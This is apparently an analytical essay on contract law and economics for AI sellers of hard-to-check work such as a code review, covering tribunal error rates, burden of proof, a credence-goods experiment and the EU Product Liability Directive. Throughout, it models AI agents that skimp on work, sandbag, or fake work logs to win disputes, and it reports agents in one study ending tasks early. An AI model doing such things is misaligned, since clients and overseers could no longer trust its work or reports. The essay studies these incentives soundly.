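The tribunal appoints an expert reviewer and follows their opinion. A strong reviewer condemns 90% of skimped reviews and 10% of careful ones. A weak reviewer condemns 45% of skimped reviews and 30% of careful ones.

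| | Strong reviewer | Weak reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Wrongful-finding rate | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Client's expected refund if it claims after a careful review | 4 | 12 |
| Is that claim worth its cost of 5? | No | Yes |
| AI's profit from a careful review | 5 | −7 |
| AI's profit from a skimped review | −1 | 17 |

With the strong reviewer, a client who received careful work expects to recover only 4 by claiming the work was bad, so it doesn't claim. The AI keeps its 45, spends 40 and earns 5. If the AI skimps, the client expects to recover 36, so it claims. The AI then receives 45, spends 10 and expects to repay 36, so it expects to lose 1. Careful work pays better, so the AI does it, and the client gets a review worth 120 for 45.

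With the weak reviewer, a false claim returns 12 on average and costs only 5 to bring, so even a client who knows the work was good will bring one. An honest AI is paid 45, spends 40 and expects to repay 12, so it loses 7. An AI that skimps spends only 10 and expects to repay 18, so it earns 17. Only dishonest AIs would stay in this market. The client would then pay 45 for a worthless review, spend 5 on the claim and recover 18 on average, so it would lose 32 and do better not to hire an AI.

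A larger stake can deter skimping, but it can also prevent the trade. Skimping saves the AI 30, and with the weak reviewer, a finding of breach is only 15 percentage points more likely after skimped work than after careful work. The stake therefore has to be at least 200, because 15% of 200 is 30. If the AI owns nothing and can forfeit only its price, the price also has to be at least 200. At a price of 200, a client who claims after a careful review recovers 60 on average and spends 5 on the claim, so its net cost is 145. The review is worth only 120 to the client, so the client and the AI do not trade, even though the review is worth three times what it costs to produce.

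The deal could still work if the AI owned property. If it charged about 100 and put up another 100 of its own money, it would have 200 at stake, and the client's net cost would fall to about 45. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AIs own property would therefore widen the range of work that an AI could credibly sell. But a careful AI would still lose all 200 in three cases out of ten, so it would need enough money or enough other contracts to survive those losses.

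The example leaves out the AI's own legal costs, which matter even if the tribunal is accurate. Kaplow notes that a lawsuit can discourage good conduct even if the defendant is almost certain to win, because defending it is expensive. An honest AI in this example earns 5, so if a claim costs it 6 to defend, it loses money even if it wins.

### A client who cannot tell whether to sue

The calculation for the strong reviewer also assumes that the client knows whether the AI skimped, even if the client cannot prove it. The company in the code review does not know. If it believes that its AI is always careful, it expects to recover only 4 from a claim, so it never sues and the AI can skimp safely.

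A client who cannot judge the work has to sue without knowing whether it has a good case. If it claims after every review, a careful AI still earns 1 and a skimping AI loses 1, so careful work is still the better choice. However, the client will pay for a claim only if it thinks more than one review in 32, or about 3%, is skimped. Some skimping will therefore continue, because if there were none the client would stop claiming. A strong reviewer can keep skimping rare but cannot eliminate it.

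When the client knows more than the tribunal, a weak reviewer can be enough. Kaplow describes a reform that lowers the standard of proof and charges claimants a filing fee. Because people with bad cases are less willing to pay the fee, the reform can sometimes deter as much bad conduct while discouraging good conduct less.

The same idea works in the example if a claim costs the client 25 and the price is 70, all of it refundable. With the weak reviewer, a claim is worth 21 after careful work and 31.5 after skimped work, so the client sues only if the AI skimped. The AI earns 30 by being careful and 28.5 by skimping, and the client gets a review worth 120 for 70. The tribunal is no better at judging reviews than before, but the high cost of a claim makes the client's decision to sue evidence of skimping.

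A client that can't judge the review can't provide that information, so its decision to claim can't depend on quality. If it always claims, a careful AI earns 9 and a skimping AI earns 28.5. If it never claims, they earn 30 and 60. The AI skimps in both cases, so it matters a lot whether the client can see bad work, even if the client could never prove it in court.

### What a finding by the expert proves

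So far the tribunal has followed the expert. Under the preponderance standard, it should first ask how likely breach is, given what the expert said. That probability depends on the expert's accuracy and on how common bad work is.

Suppose that 20 out of every 100 reviews are skimped and that clients dispute all 100. The strong reviewer condemns 18 of the 20 skimped reviews and 8 of the 80 careful ones. Of the 26 condemned reviews, 18 were skimped, so an adverse finding means that breach is 69% likely. That satisfies the preponderance standard but may not satisfy the clear and convincing standard, which lawyers often take to mean something like 75%.

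The weak reviewer condemns 9 of the 20 skimped reviews and 24 of the 80 careful ones. Only 9 of those 33 were skimped, so after an adverse finding the chance of breach is 27%. A tribunal that understood the arithmetic would reject every claim that rested on the weak reviewer alone. The honest AI would then be safe from wrongful findings, but a skimping AI would keep its whole price and earn 35.

The 69% depends on the share of reviews that are skimped, which depends partly on what the tribunal does. If the strong reviewer deterred most AIs from skimping, perhaps only 2% of reviews would be skimped. Out of 1,000 reviews, the reviewer would then condemn 18 skimped ones and 98 careful ones, so the probability of breach after an adverse finding would be only 16%. A tribunal that applied the 50% threshold strictly would stop finding breach, and the AIs would start skimping again.

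Kaplow argues that when courts exist to influence behaviour, they should set the threshold by how often good and bad conduct produce evidence of a given strength and how people would respond to a different threshold, not by the probability of breach in the case at hand. In the example, the strong reviewer is nine times as likely to condemn a skimped review as a careful one, however many reviews are skimped. But this approach can require a tribunal to order a refund from an AI that probably did good work, which most judges would find hard to accept.

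Raising the standard of proof lowers both the detection rate and the wrongful-finding rate. Suppose the tribunal finds breach only if the strong reviewer reports gross failings, and this cuts the detection rate from 0.90 to 0.60 and the wrongful-finding rate from 0.10 to 0.02. If 20% of reviews are skimped, a finding of breach is now correct 88% of the time. The stricter standard protects honest AIs better, but it also gives an AI a reason to skimp. A skimping AI expects to repay only 24 of its 45, so it earns 11, while an honest AI earns 5.

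A larger stake fixes this. If the price rises to 55 and the AI must refund all of it after a finding of breach, an honest AI earns 15 and a skimping one earns 12. A false claim is worth only about 1, so nobody brings it. A strict standard can work well with a large stake, but a lenient standard with the same stake would invite false claims. Kaplow and Shavell's *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability* (1994) examines how errors, and reducing them, affect the best size of a penalty in law enforcement generally.

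The amount of noise in the evidence should also affect the standard. Ganuza, Gomez and Penalva (2010) conclude in *Minimizing Errors, Maximizing Incentives* that legal standards should be harsher for ways of taking care that leave noisier evidence of actual behaviour. Leniency may seem fairer when conduct is hard to judge, but it could let parties benefit from being hard to judge. For AIs, this would mean a harsher standard for a reviewer whose work leaves little trace, even though that reviewer may be honest.

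The parties don't have to accept the court's usual standard. Kaplow observes that contracts also set evidence thresholds, such as the defect rate at which a buyer can reject a supplier's shipment.

### Too much care

In the worked example the AI can only do careful work or skimped work. Schwartz describes other models in which people choose how much care to take, and in these the court's mistakes can have the opposite effect and lead people to take too much care. His example is a driver who doesn't know what speed a jury will consider reasonable. Driving a little slower than is sensible makes the jury less likely to find against her, which can be worthwhile because she could otherwise have to pay for the whole accident. Unless juries differ greatly, this effect usually outweighs the temptation to drive too fast.

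An honest AI could behave like the cautious driver. Suppose that with the weak reviewer it could cut the wrongful-finding rate from 0.30 to 0.15 by spending another 2 on long explanations the client doesn't need. At a stake of 40, this would save it 6 on average, so it would write them, and clients would pay for them through higher prices. Hospitals have a similar problem with tests that doctors order mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

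The strength of this incentive depends on what the AI has to pay. Schwartz reports an objection by Marcel Kahan. Suppose a ten-foot fence around a cricket ground is high enough, all things considered, but courts wrongly insist on eleven feet. If the owner is liable only for injuries that an eleven-foot fence would have prevented, the owner will still build ten feet, because the extra foot costs more than the injuries it would prevent. Likewise, an AI that owes damages only for break-ins that a careful review would have prevented has little reason to overdo its work. But a full refund does not depend on how much harm the AI caused, so an AI that risks losing its entire price over a minor lapse has good reason to be too careful.

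These models would be more useful if we knew how often courts are wrong. Schwartz complained in 1998 that there was no evidence about the errors courts make or how those errors affect behaviour, and that the theory had therefore produced no useful predictions. There is even less evidence for AI parties, since no court has yet decided a dispute in which an AI sued for its fee. The rates of 90% and 45% in the example are illustrative, and real tribunals could be better than the strong reviewer on some tasks and worse than the weak one on others.

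### An experiment with credence goods

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, ran an experiment on how people behave when buyers cannot judge what they are buying. The 936 students played in groups of four buyers and four sellers for 16 rounds.

In each round, a buyer had a minor or a major problem, with equal probability, and did not know which. A seller posted one price for a low-quality treatment and another for a high-quality one, and the buyer decided whether to trade. The seller learned what the buyer needed only after the buyer agreed to trade, then chose a treatment and charged one of the two prices. The low-quality treatment cost the seller 2 points and fixed only minor problems. The high-quality treatment cost 6 points and fixed both kinds. A buyer gained 10 points from a solved problem and nothing from an unsolved one, and paid the price either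 way. If they didn't trade, each received 1.6 points. Four points were worth one euro, and participants earned about 14 euros on average.

The researchers tested two rules. Under liability, the seller had to provide a treatment good enough to solve the buyer's problem, but could provide the cheaper treatment and charge the higher price. Under verifiability, the seller could charge only for the treatment actually provided, but could provide one that didn't solve the problem. Verifiability here is a rule about billing, as if a customer could check that a mechanic had replaced the part on the bill. It doesn't mean the buyer could prove anything to a court.

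If everyone cares only about points, the market should collapse without either rule. The seller will always provide the low-quality treatment and charge the higher price. That treatment solves the problem only half the time. Because prices are whole numbers and staying out is worth 1.6 points, the buyer will pay at most 3 points. At that price the seller would earn only 1 point and would rather stay out.

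Either rule on its own should restore full trade. Liability does so directly, because it ensures that the buyer's problem is solved. Verifiability should work through prices. If a seller charges 6 points for the low quality and 10 for the high quality, it earns 4 points either way and has no reason to provide the wrong one.

In the basic version of the market, where buyers could neither recognise sellers nor choose among them, the two rules produced very different results.

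| | Neither rule | Liability only | Verifiability only | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible trades that took place | 45% | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| Possible gains from trade achieved | 18% | 84% | 16% | 81% |
| Buyers with a major problem who got the low-quality treatment | 53% | Not possible | 60% | Not possible |

Liability worked about as well as the theory predicted, but verifiability made almost no difference. Sellers rarely posted prices that would have made them indifferent between the treatments (about 4% of offers when verifiability was the only rule). The most common offer was 6 points for the low-quality treatment and 8 for the high-quality one. It would have divided the gains equally if sellers had been honest, but it earned them 4 points on the low-quality treatment and 2 on the high-quality one. Dulleck and colleagues suspect that many sellers cared about fairness between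 themselves and buyers, which the simple theory ignores. They also note the irony that Dulleck and Kerschbamer's earlier survey had advised customers to ask for the replaced part.

The experiment's 16 versions also varied whether buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before and whether they could choose among four sellers. The market achieved at least 71% of the possible gains in every version with liability, and at most 46% in any version without it. When neither rule applied, letting buyers recognise sellers raised trade from 45% to 63%. Overcharging, in which the seller bills a low-quality treatment at the higher price, fell from 88% to 62% of cases. But sellers still gave the low-quality treatment to 56% of buyers with a major problem, about as many as before. Competition raised trade to 73% and lowered prices, but many of the deals were bad, and the market still achieved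 only 13% of the possible gains.

With neither rule in force, 27% of sellers provided the appropriate quality in all 16 rounds, contrary to what premise 1 assumes. This helped individual buyers, but the market still failed because buyers could not identify honest sellers in advance. Buyers earned an average of 1 point per round, less than the 1.6 they would have received by never trading. The 27% figure is also weak evidence about AI sellers. Copies of one AI model might be much more alike than a group of students, so a client would find nearly all of them honest or nearly all of them dishonest.

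The more serious limit is that the computer enforced liability by removing the seller's option to provide a treatment that didn't solve the problem. No buyer sued, and no tribunal decided whether the seller had kept the rule. In effect, the rule had perfect detection, no wrongful findings and no legal costs, so it was better than even the strong reviewer. The experiment therefore shows how much a market can gain from perfect enforcement of quality, but not whether a court could achieve it or what would happen if liability came with the weak reviewer's mistakes.

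Dulleck and colleagues acknowledge that strict liability needs a result a court can check, and give the example of a patient who knows the pain has not gone away but can't prove it. The result can also depend on what the customer does. A software company might add a new flaw after the review, or ignore one of the twelve that the AI reported, and then blame the AI for the break-in.

The buyers also had the advantage of learning their earnings after every round, so a buyer with an unsolved problem knew immediately that the seller had cheated. In the two basic conditions without liability, buyers agreed to trade in the next round 57% of the time after a successful treatment, but only 32% of the time after a failed one. The company in the code review would learn of the failure only if someone found the thirteenth flaw, and until then it might keep hiring the AI that missed it.

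## Who has to prove it: the burden of proof

A tribunal that cannot tell whether a review was careful still has to decide who keeps the money. It uses the burden of proof, the rule that one side must prove a disputed fact and loses if the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. When work is hard to evaluate, the evidence will often be missing, so this rule can matter more than anything the AI promised about quality.

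### Producing evidence and persuading the tribunal

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two separate duties. *Economics of Evidence and Proof* defines the burden of production as the duty to come forward with evidence on a disputed fact. A side that has this duty and offers no evidence loses without its opponent having to answer. If the tribunal has heard everyone and still cannot decide, the side with the burden of persuasion loses.

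If the company in the code review sues for a refund and offers only its opinion that the review was superficial, it has not met its burden of production, and the AI does not have to respond. If an expert instead testifies for the company that the AI never opened the password-reset code, the AI will probably lose unless it responds. If the AI then brings its own expert and the tribunal finds the two equally believable, the company loses, because it still has the burden of persuasion.

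Under the preponderance standard, the burden of persuasion decides only exact ties, but it matters far more under a stricter standard. If clear and convincing evidence means 75% certainty, a company that must prove breach loses whenever breach is less than 75% likely, and an AI that must prove careful work loses whenever breach is more than 25% likely. So whoever has the burden loses when the likelihood of breach is between 25% and 75%. Many disputes over hard-to-evaluate work would fall in that range. In the earlier example, even a strong reviewer's adverse finding made breach only 69% likely.

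### Who proves what by default

Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, explain that American courts generally put the burden on whoever asks them to change the status quo. A plaintiff suing for breach must prove that there was a contract, that the plaintiff met any conditions on the defendant's duty, and that the defendant did not perform. The defendant must produce the evidence for separate excuses, for example that the plaintiff released it from the contract or that performance became impossible. A seller who sues for an unpaid price must therefore prove that it did what it contracted to do.

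For sales of goods, American states have adopted the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on business transactions. Under section 2-607(4), a buyer who has accepted goods must prove any breach (New York State Senate, *Effect of Acceptance; Notice of Breach; Burden of Establishing Breach After Acceptance*). The buyer also owes the contract price, and it loses every remedy if it does not notify the seller within a reasonable time after it discovered the breach or should have discovered it. A buyer who rejects the goods can withhold payment, and a seller who sues for the price must then prove that the goods were as promised. A code review is a service, so a court would apply these rules only by analogy.

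Two old cases about ambiguous words show that the outcome can depend on who sues. In Raffles v. Wichelhaus, a buyer agreed to take cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called Peerless, but two ships of that name made the voyage, one leaving in October and one in December. The buyer refused the December cargo, and the seller sued and lost. In Frigaliment v. B.N.S., a buyer accepted a shipment of chicken, then sued because the seller had sent low-grade fowl and the buyer took "chicken" to mean young broilers. The buyer lost. The contracts scholar Allan Farnsworth, whom Scott and Triantis quote, explains both results by the burden of proof, since neither plaintiff could prove that its meaning was the agreed one. If the buyer of the chickens had rejected them and let the seller sue, it might have won.

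The code review works the same way. In the break-in dispute, the company has already paid and wants its money back, so it has to sue and prove that the AI skimped. In the fee dispute, the company has kept its money, so the AI has to sue and, on Scott and Triantis's account, prove that it was careful. If the report were the same and the evidence equally thin in both disputes, the AI would win the first and lose the second because of who held the money when the dispute began.

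The rule for the fee dispute is less settled than this suggests. *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* (Sanchirico, 2008) summarises contract law as requiring the defendant to prove a defence that the plaintiff failed to perform. Under that rule, the company would have to prove skimping in both disputes. A court could reach either result, depending on whether it treats careful work as a condition the AI must meet before the company owes the fee, or careless work as the company's defence. An AI could avoid this argument by collecting its fee first.

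### When neither side has evidence

When neither side has evidence, shifting the burden of proof from the client to the AI only swaps one of the goods game's two fallback rules for the other. If the client has the burden, the detection rate and the wrongful-finding rate are both 0%, so the AI can skimp safely. If the AI has the burden, both rates are 100%, and an AI that expects this will not take the work.

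The earlier worked example shows the size of the effect. The client pays the AI $45,000 in advance. A careful review costs the AI $40,000 and a skimped one costs it $10,000, and it must repay $40,000 if it is found in breach. Suppose the client files a claim after every review.

| Who has the burden, and what evidence exists | Profit from a careful review | Profit from a skimped review |
|---|---|---|
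| Client has the burden, no evidence | 5 | 35 |
| AI has the burden, no evidence | −35 | −5 |
| AI has the burden, only a careful AI has a convincing record | 2 | −5 |
| AI has the burden, a skimping AI can fake the record | 2 | 30 |

When there is no evidence, an AI earns 30 more by skimping than by working carefully, regardless of who has the burden of proof. Moving the burden to the AI lowers its earnings by 40 whether it skimps or works carefully.

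Putting the burden of proof on the AI helps once a careful AI has evidence of its work. The third row assumes that a careful AI can present a record at a cost of 1 and that the tribunal accepts it 95% of the time, so the AI repays 2 on average. A skimping AI has no such record and repays 40, so careful work now pays better. The client could not have produced the record itself, so the record reaches the tribunal only because the AI has the burden of proof.

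In the last row, a skimping AI can spend 3 on a false record that the tribunal accepts just as often, so skimping becomes profitable again. Scott and Triantis note in general terms that the side with better information can often misrepresent the truth more cheaply than its opponent. Shifting the burden therefore improves behaviour only if it brings out evidence that careful AIs have and careless ones cannot easily fake.

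### Cheaper access to proof

Hay and Spier (1997) argue in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* that courts can use the burden of proof to save money on litigation. In their model, one body of evidence settles the disputed question, and both sides can present it and know what it shows.

Suppose the client has the burden in such a case. The AI never presents the evidence. If the evidence shows skimping, presenting it would only hurt the AI, and if it shows care, the AI wins without it. The client presents the evidence only if it shows skimping. When the client is silent, the tribunal can safely conclude that the work was good. If the AI has the burden, the roles are reversed and the AI presents the evidence only if it shows care. The tribunal reaches the right answer either way, so the burden affects only who pays for the proof and how often. The client should have it if

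probability of breach × client's cost of proving breach < probability of sound work × AI's cost of proving sound work.

If 90% of reviews are sound, the client should have the burden unless proving breach would cost it more than nine times what proving soundness would cost the AI. Hay and Spier think this roughly explains the usual rule. Most people keep their contracts and obey the law most of the time, and the two sides' costs are often similar because each can demand the other's documents. A code review could be an exception. If the client needed a second full review costing $40,000 to prove breach, and the AI could hand over a log for $1,000, the AI should have the burden.

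However, the company would not know what a second review would show until it had paid for one. Hay and Spier's model assumes that both sides have the same evidence, but work is hard to evaluate largely because they do not. Hay and Spier also find that the burden of proof does not affect how careful people are if the legal standard of care is efficient, because careless people always lose and careful people always win. So the burden does not change incentives when both sides have perfect evidence, and it cannot improve them when neither side has any. It can improve them when one side can get evidence that the other cannot.

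### Facts that only one side knows

A tribunal can draw conclusions from a party's silence when that party knows the facts and the other does not. If everyone knows that the AI has a complete log and the AI declines to produce it, the log probably shows something bad. Scott and Triantis report that several economists would put the burden on the better-informed party for this reason. They add that silence means much less if the party might not have the evidence.

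The meaning of silence also depends on what people expect. Hay and Spier point out that if AIs expect tribunals to count silence against them, those with good logs will produce them, and only those with bad logs will stay silent. If they expect silence to be harmless, none will bother to produce logs, and tribunals can infer nothing from silence. A clear burden of proof lets everyone know which to expect. *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (2007) reaches a similar conclusion for accident cases in which evidence about care is imperfect and the parties can distort it. The ordinary standard of proof can give people the right incentives, but it can also produce bad outcomes, and instructions about the burden help courts avoid these.

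Courts already shift some burdens to the side with better access to information. If goods are damaged while someone else is storing them, courts presume that the keeper was careless. American taxpayers generally have to prove their case in tax court because they know their own finances. A debtor who claims to have repaid a loan has to prove it, since it is easier to produce a receipt than to prove that no payment was made. But Scott and Triantis find that, overall, access to information is a poor predictor of where courts place the burden. In an ordinary contract case, the plaintiff has to prove breach even though the defendant knows far more about its own conduct.

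An AI knows what it did, which seems a good reason to shift the burden of proof to it, but a tribunal will want more than the AI's word, and someone else may hold the records. If the AI runs on its developer's servers, the developer may have the log of every file opened and every test run. The developer is not a party to the contract, and it may not want a tribunal to learn that its model skimps, or to see how the model works. If the AI works inside the client's own systems, as a company worried about its source code might insist, the client has the log and can end the AI's access on the day of delivery. The AI itself may keep no records, and a new copy of the same model remembers nothing about the job unless someone saved its notes.

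If the client has the logs but the AI has the burden, a careful AI loses because it cannot show its work, as in the second row of the table. The client would also have a reason to get rid of the logs, though a tribunal may draw an inference against a party that destroys records. That client should have the burden of proving which files the AI opened, even though the AI did the work. If the AI keeps its own log, it should have the burden. If only the developer has the log, moving the burden between the client and the AI does not help much unless one of them can make the developer produce it. A court can often order an outsider to hand over documents, but an arbitrator usually has less power to do so.

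Courts assign the burden separately for each disputed fact, so each side may have to prove different facts in the same case. It could be fair to make an AI prove that it ran the tests it listed, if it has the log. It would be much less fair to make the AI prove that it did not sandbag, or deliberately underperform. If anyone knows whether it held back, the AI does, but even an AI that worked carefully has no document showing that it could not have done better.

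### Inferring fault from the accident

Sometimes an accident is itself evidence of carelessness. According to Hay and Spier, courts use the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself") to put the burden of proof on the defendant when an accident is of a kind that generally results from negligence. Their example is a surgeon who leaves an instrument inside a patient. Careful surgeons almost never do this, so the surgeon should have to explain it. An unsuccessful operation alone would not put the burden on the surgeon.

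The company in the break-in dispute would like to use the thirteenth flaw this way. Suppose that 10% of reviews are skimped, and that a serious missed flaw later comes to light after 60% of skimped reviews and 20% of careful ones. Out of 1,000 reviews, 60 skimped ones and 180 careful ones are then found to have missed a serious flaw, so a review found to have missed one is only 25% likely to have been skimped. Now suppose the missed flaw is an administrator's password written in plain text at the top of the main file, which 30% of skimped reviews miss but only 1% of careful ones. Then 30 skimped reviews and 9 careful ones miss it, so a review that missed it is 77% likely to have been skimped.

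In an example from Hay and Spier, 90% of people comply with the law and proof costs the plaintiff 50% more than the defendant. In that case, the plaintiff should bear the burden of proof unless the accident is more than six times as likely after a breach as after compliance. The AI is three times as likely to miss the ordinary flaw if it skimps, and thirty times as likely to miss the plain-text password. On those figures, the company should have to prove its case about the ordinary flaw, and the AI should have to explain how it missed the password.

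These calculations require an estimate of how often careful AIs make each kind of mistake, and human reviewers' error rates may be a poor guide. Some courts also ask whether the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury, which a reviewer of another company's code does not have. In the fee dispute, no accident has happened, so the doctrine doesn't help either side.

### The case for leaving the burden on the client

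Sanchirico finds that if a lawsuit is meant to influence how one party behaves, the incentive is strongest when the other party has the burden of proof. This fits the usual pattern in the law. In accident cases, the victim has to prove that the driver was careless, while the driver usually has to prove that the victim was careless too.

An example from Scott and Triantis shows one way this can happen. An agent's job costs it $100 to do, and it owes $105 in damages if it doesn't do it. Proving that it did the job would cost it another $10. If the client has the burden of proof, the client sues only if the agent didn't do the job, so the agent is $5 better off doing it. If the agent has the burden, it pays for proof only if it does the job, which raises the cost of doing the job to $110, so the agent is $5 better off not doing it and paying the damages.

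Putting the burden of proof on the defendant can also encourage false claims. Hay and Spier observe that a defendant who must prove its innocence will pay something to avoid the expense of doing so. In this example, a client who knows that the agent did the job could still threaten to sue and settle for anything up to $10.

The tax depends on the cost of proof. If the agent could prove performance for $1, it would be $4 better off doing the job even with the burden. An AI could therefore accept the burden if it can produce a convincing log almost for free, but not if it needs to hire experts for every dispute. Raising the damages to $115 would also restore the incentive to do the job, but it would make wrongful findings more expensive for honest agents.

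Scott and Triantis assume in this example that the tribunal makes no mistakes. The example also requires the client to know whether the agent did the job, and buyers of hard-to-evaluate work usually don't. It is therefore a good argument against making honest AIs pay for expensive proof, but it does not show that the client's claims will deter a dishonest AI.

### The EU's rules on defective products

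The closest current law on proof and AI is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. It applies to products that reach the market or go into service after 9 December 2026, and replaces a 1985 directive. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and cloud services. A manufacturer is liable without fault, so an injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness.

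Article 9 lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate, once the claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that defendants can ask for disclosure too, and that courts must protect trade secrets.

Under Article 10, a court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence. It can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, even after disclosure. The claimant then has to show only that the defect or the link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. Mondaq's *Radical changes to Europe’s product liability rules adopted* notes that the threshold is "plausible" for disclosure and "likely" for the presumption. The National Law Review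 quotes the legislators' reason for the change, that manufacturers "have expert knowledge and are better informed than the injured person".

Judged by the table above, the presumption against a defendant who withholds evidence is well designed. A manufacturer with good records can avoid it by handing them over, so it encourages disclosure and does little harm to honest manufacturers. The presumption for complex products is riskier because it applies when the evidence is poor even after disclosure, and a careful manufacturer may have nothing to rebut it with. The requirement to show that a defect is likely limits this risk. In the earlier example, an adverse finding from the weak reviewer made breach only 27% likely, so it would not meet that requirement by itself.

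The Directive covers harm from products, not disputes over whether someone performed a contract. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect (Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026)), which is a different question from whether a report was worth its price. Only natural persons (human beings) can claim, and services in general are outside its scope. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) adds that the Directive covers harm to people, not lost money. JPMorgan, for example, leaves its customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. The European Commission's original proposal expressly left warranty claims to other law, as EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* records.

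The company in the code review could still be a defendant under the Directive. If the break-in destroyed a user's family photographs, the user could sue the company with the help of Articles 9 and 10, and the company could not reduce its liability by blaming the hacker. If the company then tried to recover the money from its reviewer under their contract, it would have to prove breach in the ordinary way, without the help of either article.

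EU member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and their progress was uneven. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late October that Germany had taken significant steps while Spain was at an early stage. In early December, Matheson reported that the Irish government expected to meet the deadline but had not published a draft law.

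A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for fault-based claims over damage by AI systems, but it too covered only claims outside contract. The Commission has withdrawn it. Jahangir (2026) interviewed an Italian member of the European Parliament about the gaps this left in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back. Italy now has its own decree, in force since 30 September 2026, which lets people harmed by an AI system obtain disclosure of evidence and rely on a rebuttable presumption of causation (Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*).

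### Burdens set by contract

Parties to a contract can choose their own burden of proof. Scott and Triantis found no case that directly decides whether American courts must respect the choice, but they believe courts would enforce reasonable clauses. Courts already enforce agreements to arbitrate or to shorten the time for suing, which interfere with a defendant's right to a trial at least as much. Parties have less freedom in consumer contracts. EU law's list of terms that may be unfair includes clauses that put an extra burden of proof on the consumer.

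The simplest method is an explicit clause. Scott and Triantis describe a contract in which the company DAOU Systems promises to cover its directors' legal costs if they acted in good faith. Normally a director who sues for the money would have to prove good faith. The contract instead presumes good faith and requires the company to disprove it by clear and convincing evidence. In 2005 Scott and Triantis found 134 indemnity contracts in one database that raised the standard of proof in this way.

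Scott and Triantis see the clause as a compromise. If the company always had to pay, directors could misbehave at its expense, but if directors had to prove good faith, the company could threaten honest ones with false accusations. An AI and its client face a similar choice between unconditional payment and payment only for work that the AI can prove was careful. A presumption that the work was careful lies between the two, and the parties can adjust it by changing the standard of proof. Scott and Triantis also suspect that some of these clauses are a discreet way to avoid the legal requirement of good faith. A powerful AI seller could likewise use a strong presumption to escape its promise of care.

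A contract's wording can shift the burden of proof without mentioning it. Many franchise agreements forbid a franchisee to transfer the business without the franchisor's consent, which the franchisor may not unreasonably withhold. The franchisee then has to prove that a refusal was unreasonable. If the contract instead allowed reasonable transfers, the franchisor would have to prove that a transfer was unreasonable. Similarly, "the client will pay if the review was careful" suggests that the AI has to prove care, while "the client will pay unless the review was careless" suggests that the client has to prove carelessness.

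The timing of payment also shifts the burden of proof, because it affects who has to sue. In construction contracts, an owner who pays for each stage in advance has to sue if the work is bad, while an owner who pays afterwards can make the builder sue for payment. Scott and Triantis note that paying in advance discourages false claims by the owner but may encourage the builder to cut corners. Neither arrangement is likely to give the builder ideal incentives.

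Under some contracts, the burden of proof moves back and forth. In Jacob & Youngs v. Kent, the builder's final payment was due when the architect issued a certificate. In most such contracts, the certificate creates a presumption that the builder did the work, which the owner can rebut by showing fraud, bias or mistake. In International Harvester v. Calvin, a truck manufacturer ended a dealer's franchise because the dealer had not won a reasonable share of the local market. The manufacturer only had to swear that the dealer had fallen short and show that it had given notice. The dealer then had to prove that it had complied, or offer evidence that the manufacturer had a hidden motive. The dealer offered such evidence, so the manufacturer had to prove that it would have ended the franchise anyway. The manufacturer succeeded by showing that the dealer's market share was 6%, while other dealers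 in the area averaged 15.3%.

A contract for a code review could use a similar sequence. The AI would first produce a log of the files it opened and the tests it ran, which would create a presumption of care. The client would then have to identify a specific failure, such as a skipped file or a test result it could not reproduce, and the AI would have to explain it. If the client's systems held the log, the client would have to hand it over before claiming a refund or refusing to pay. The same sequence would apply whoever sued, so holding the money would not reduce what either side had to prove.

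## Evidence from the work itself: experts, repetition, sampling and AI evaluators

The party with the burden of proof can look first for evidence in the work itself, which in the code review means the report and the code it describes. A human expert can read both. Another reviewer can redo the review or check a random part of it in depth. The company can hide known flaws in the code and count how many the AI finds, or it can ask another AI for a verdict. Each method has a detection rate and a wrongful-finding rate, like the imaginary strong and weak reviewers in the earlier example. Researchers have recently measured how well people and models judge real AI work, but they have often measured only one of the two rates.

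### Expert reviewers

Courts usually ask a human expert, who compares the work with what a competent professional would have delivered. This is slow for a security review because the expert also has to look for flaws the report left out.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested how experts judge AI work that has no answer key. The study took the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each question to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors to write a paper good enough for such a conference. Researchers who had spent months on the same question then graded the result as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6. One paper scored 2 and the other scored 1, and both graders were confident in recommending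 rejection.

The graders gave reasons that other people could check. One objected that the agent had concluded no signal could work after only a few had failed. The other objected to hand-picked data. But they knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, which could have made them harsher. Each review took days of an expert's time, so the researchers could study only two papers. Both papers were bad, so the study shows that experts can reject poor AI work but doesn't measure how often they would reject good work.

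A rejection does not settle whether there was a breach either. It would show one if the agent had promised a publishable paper, but not necessarily if it had promised reasonable care. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewing software had rejected it again. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this apparent skimping to the agents' poor sense of what they could do in the time. An expert who read only the papers would not have known about the unspent budget.

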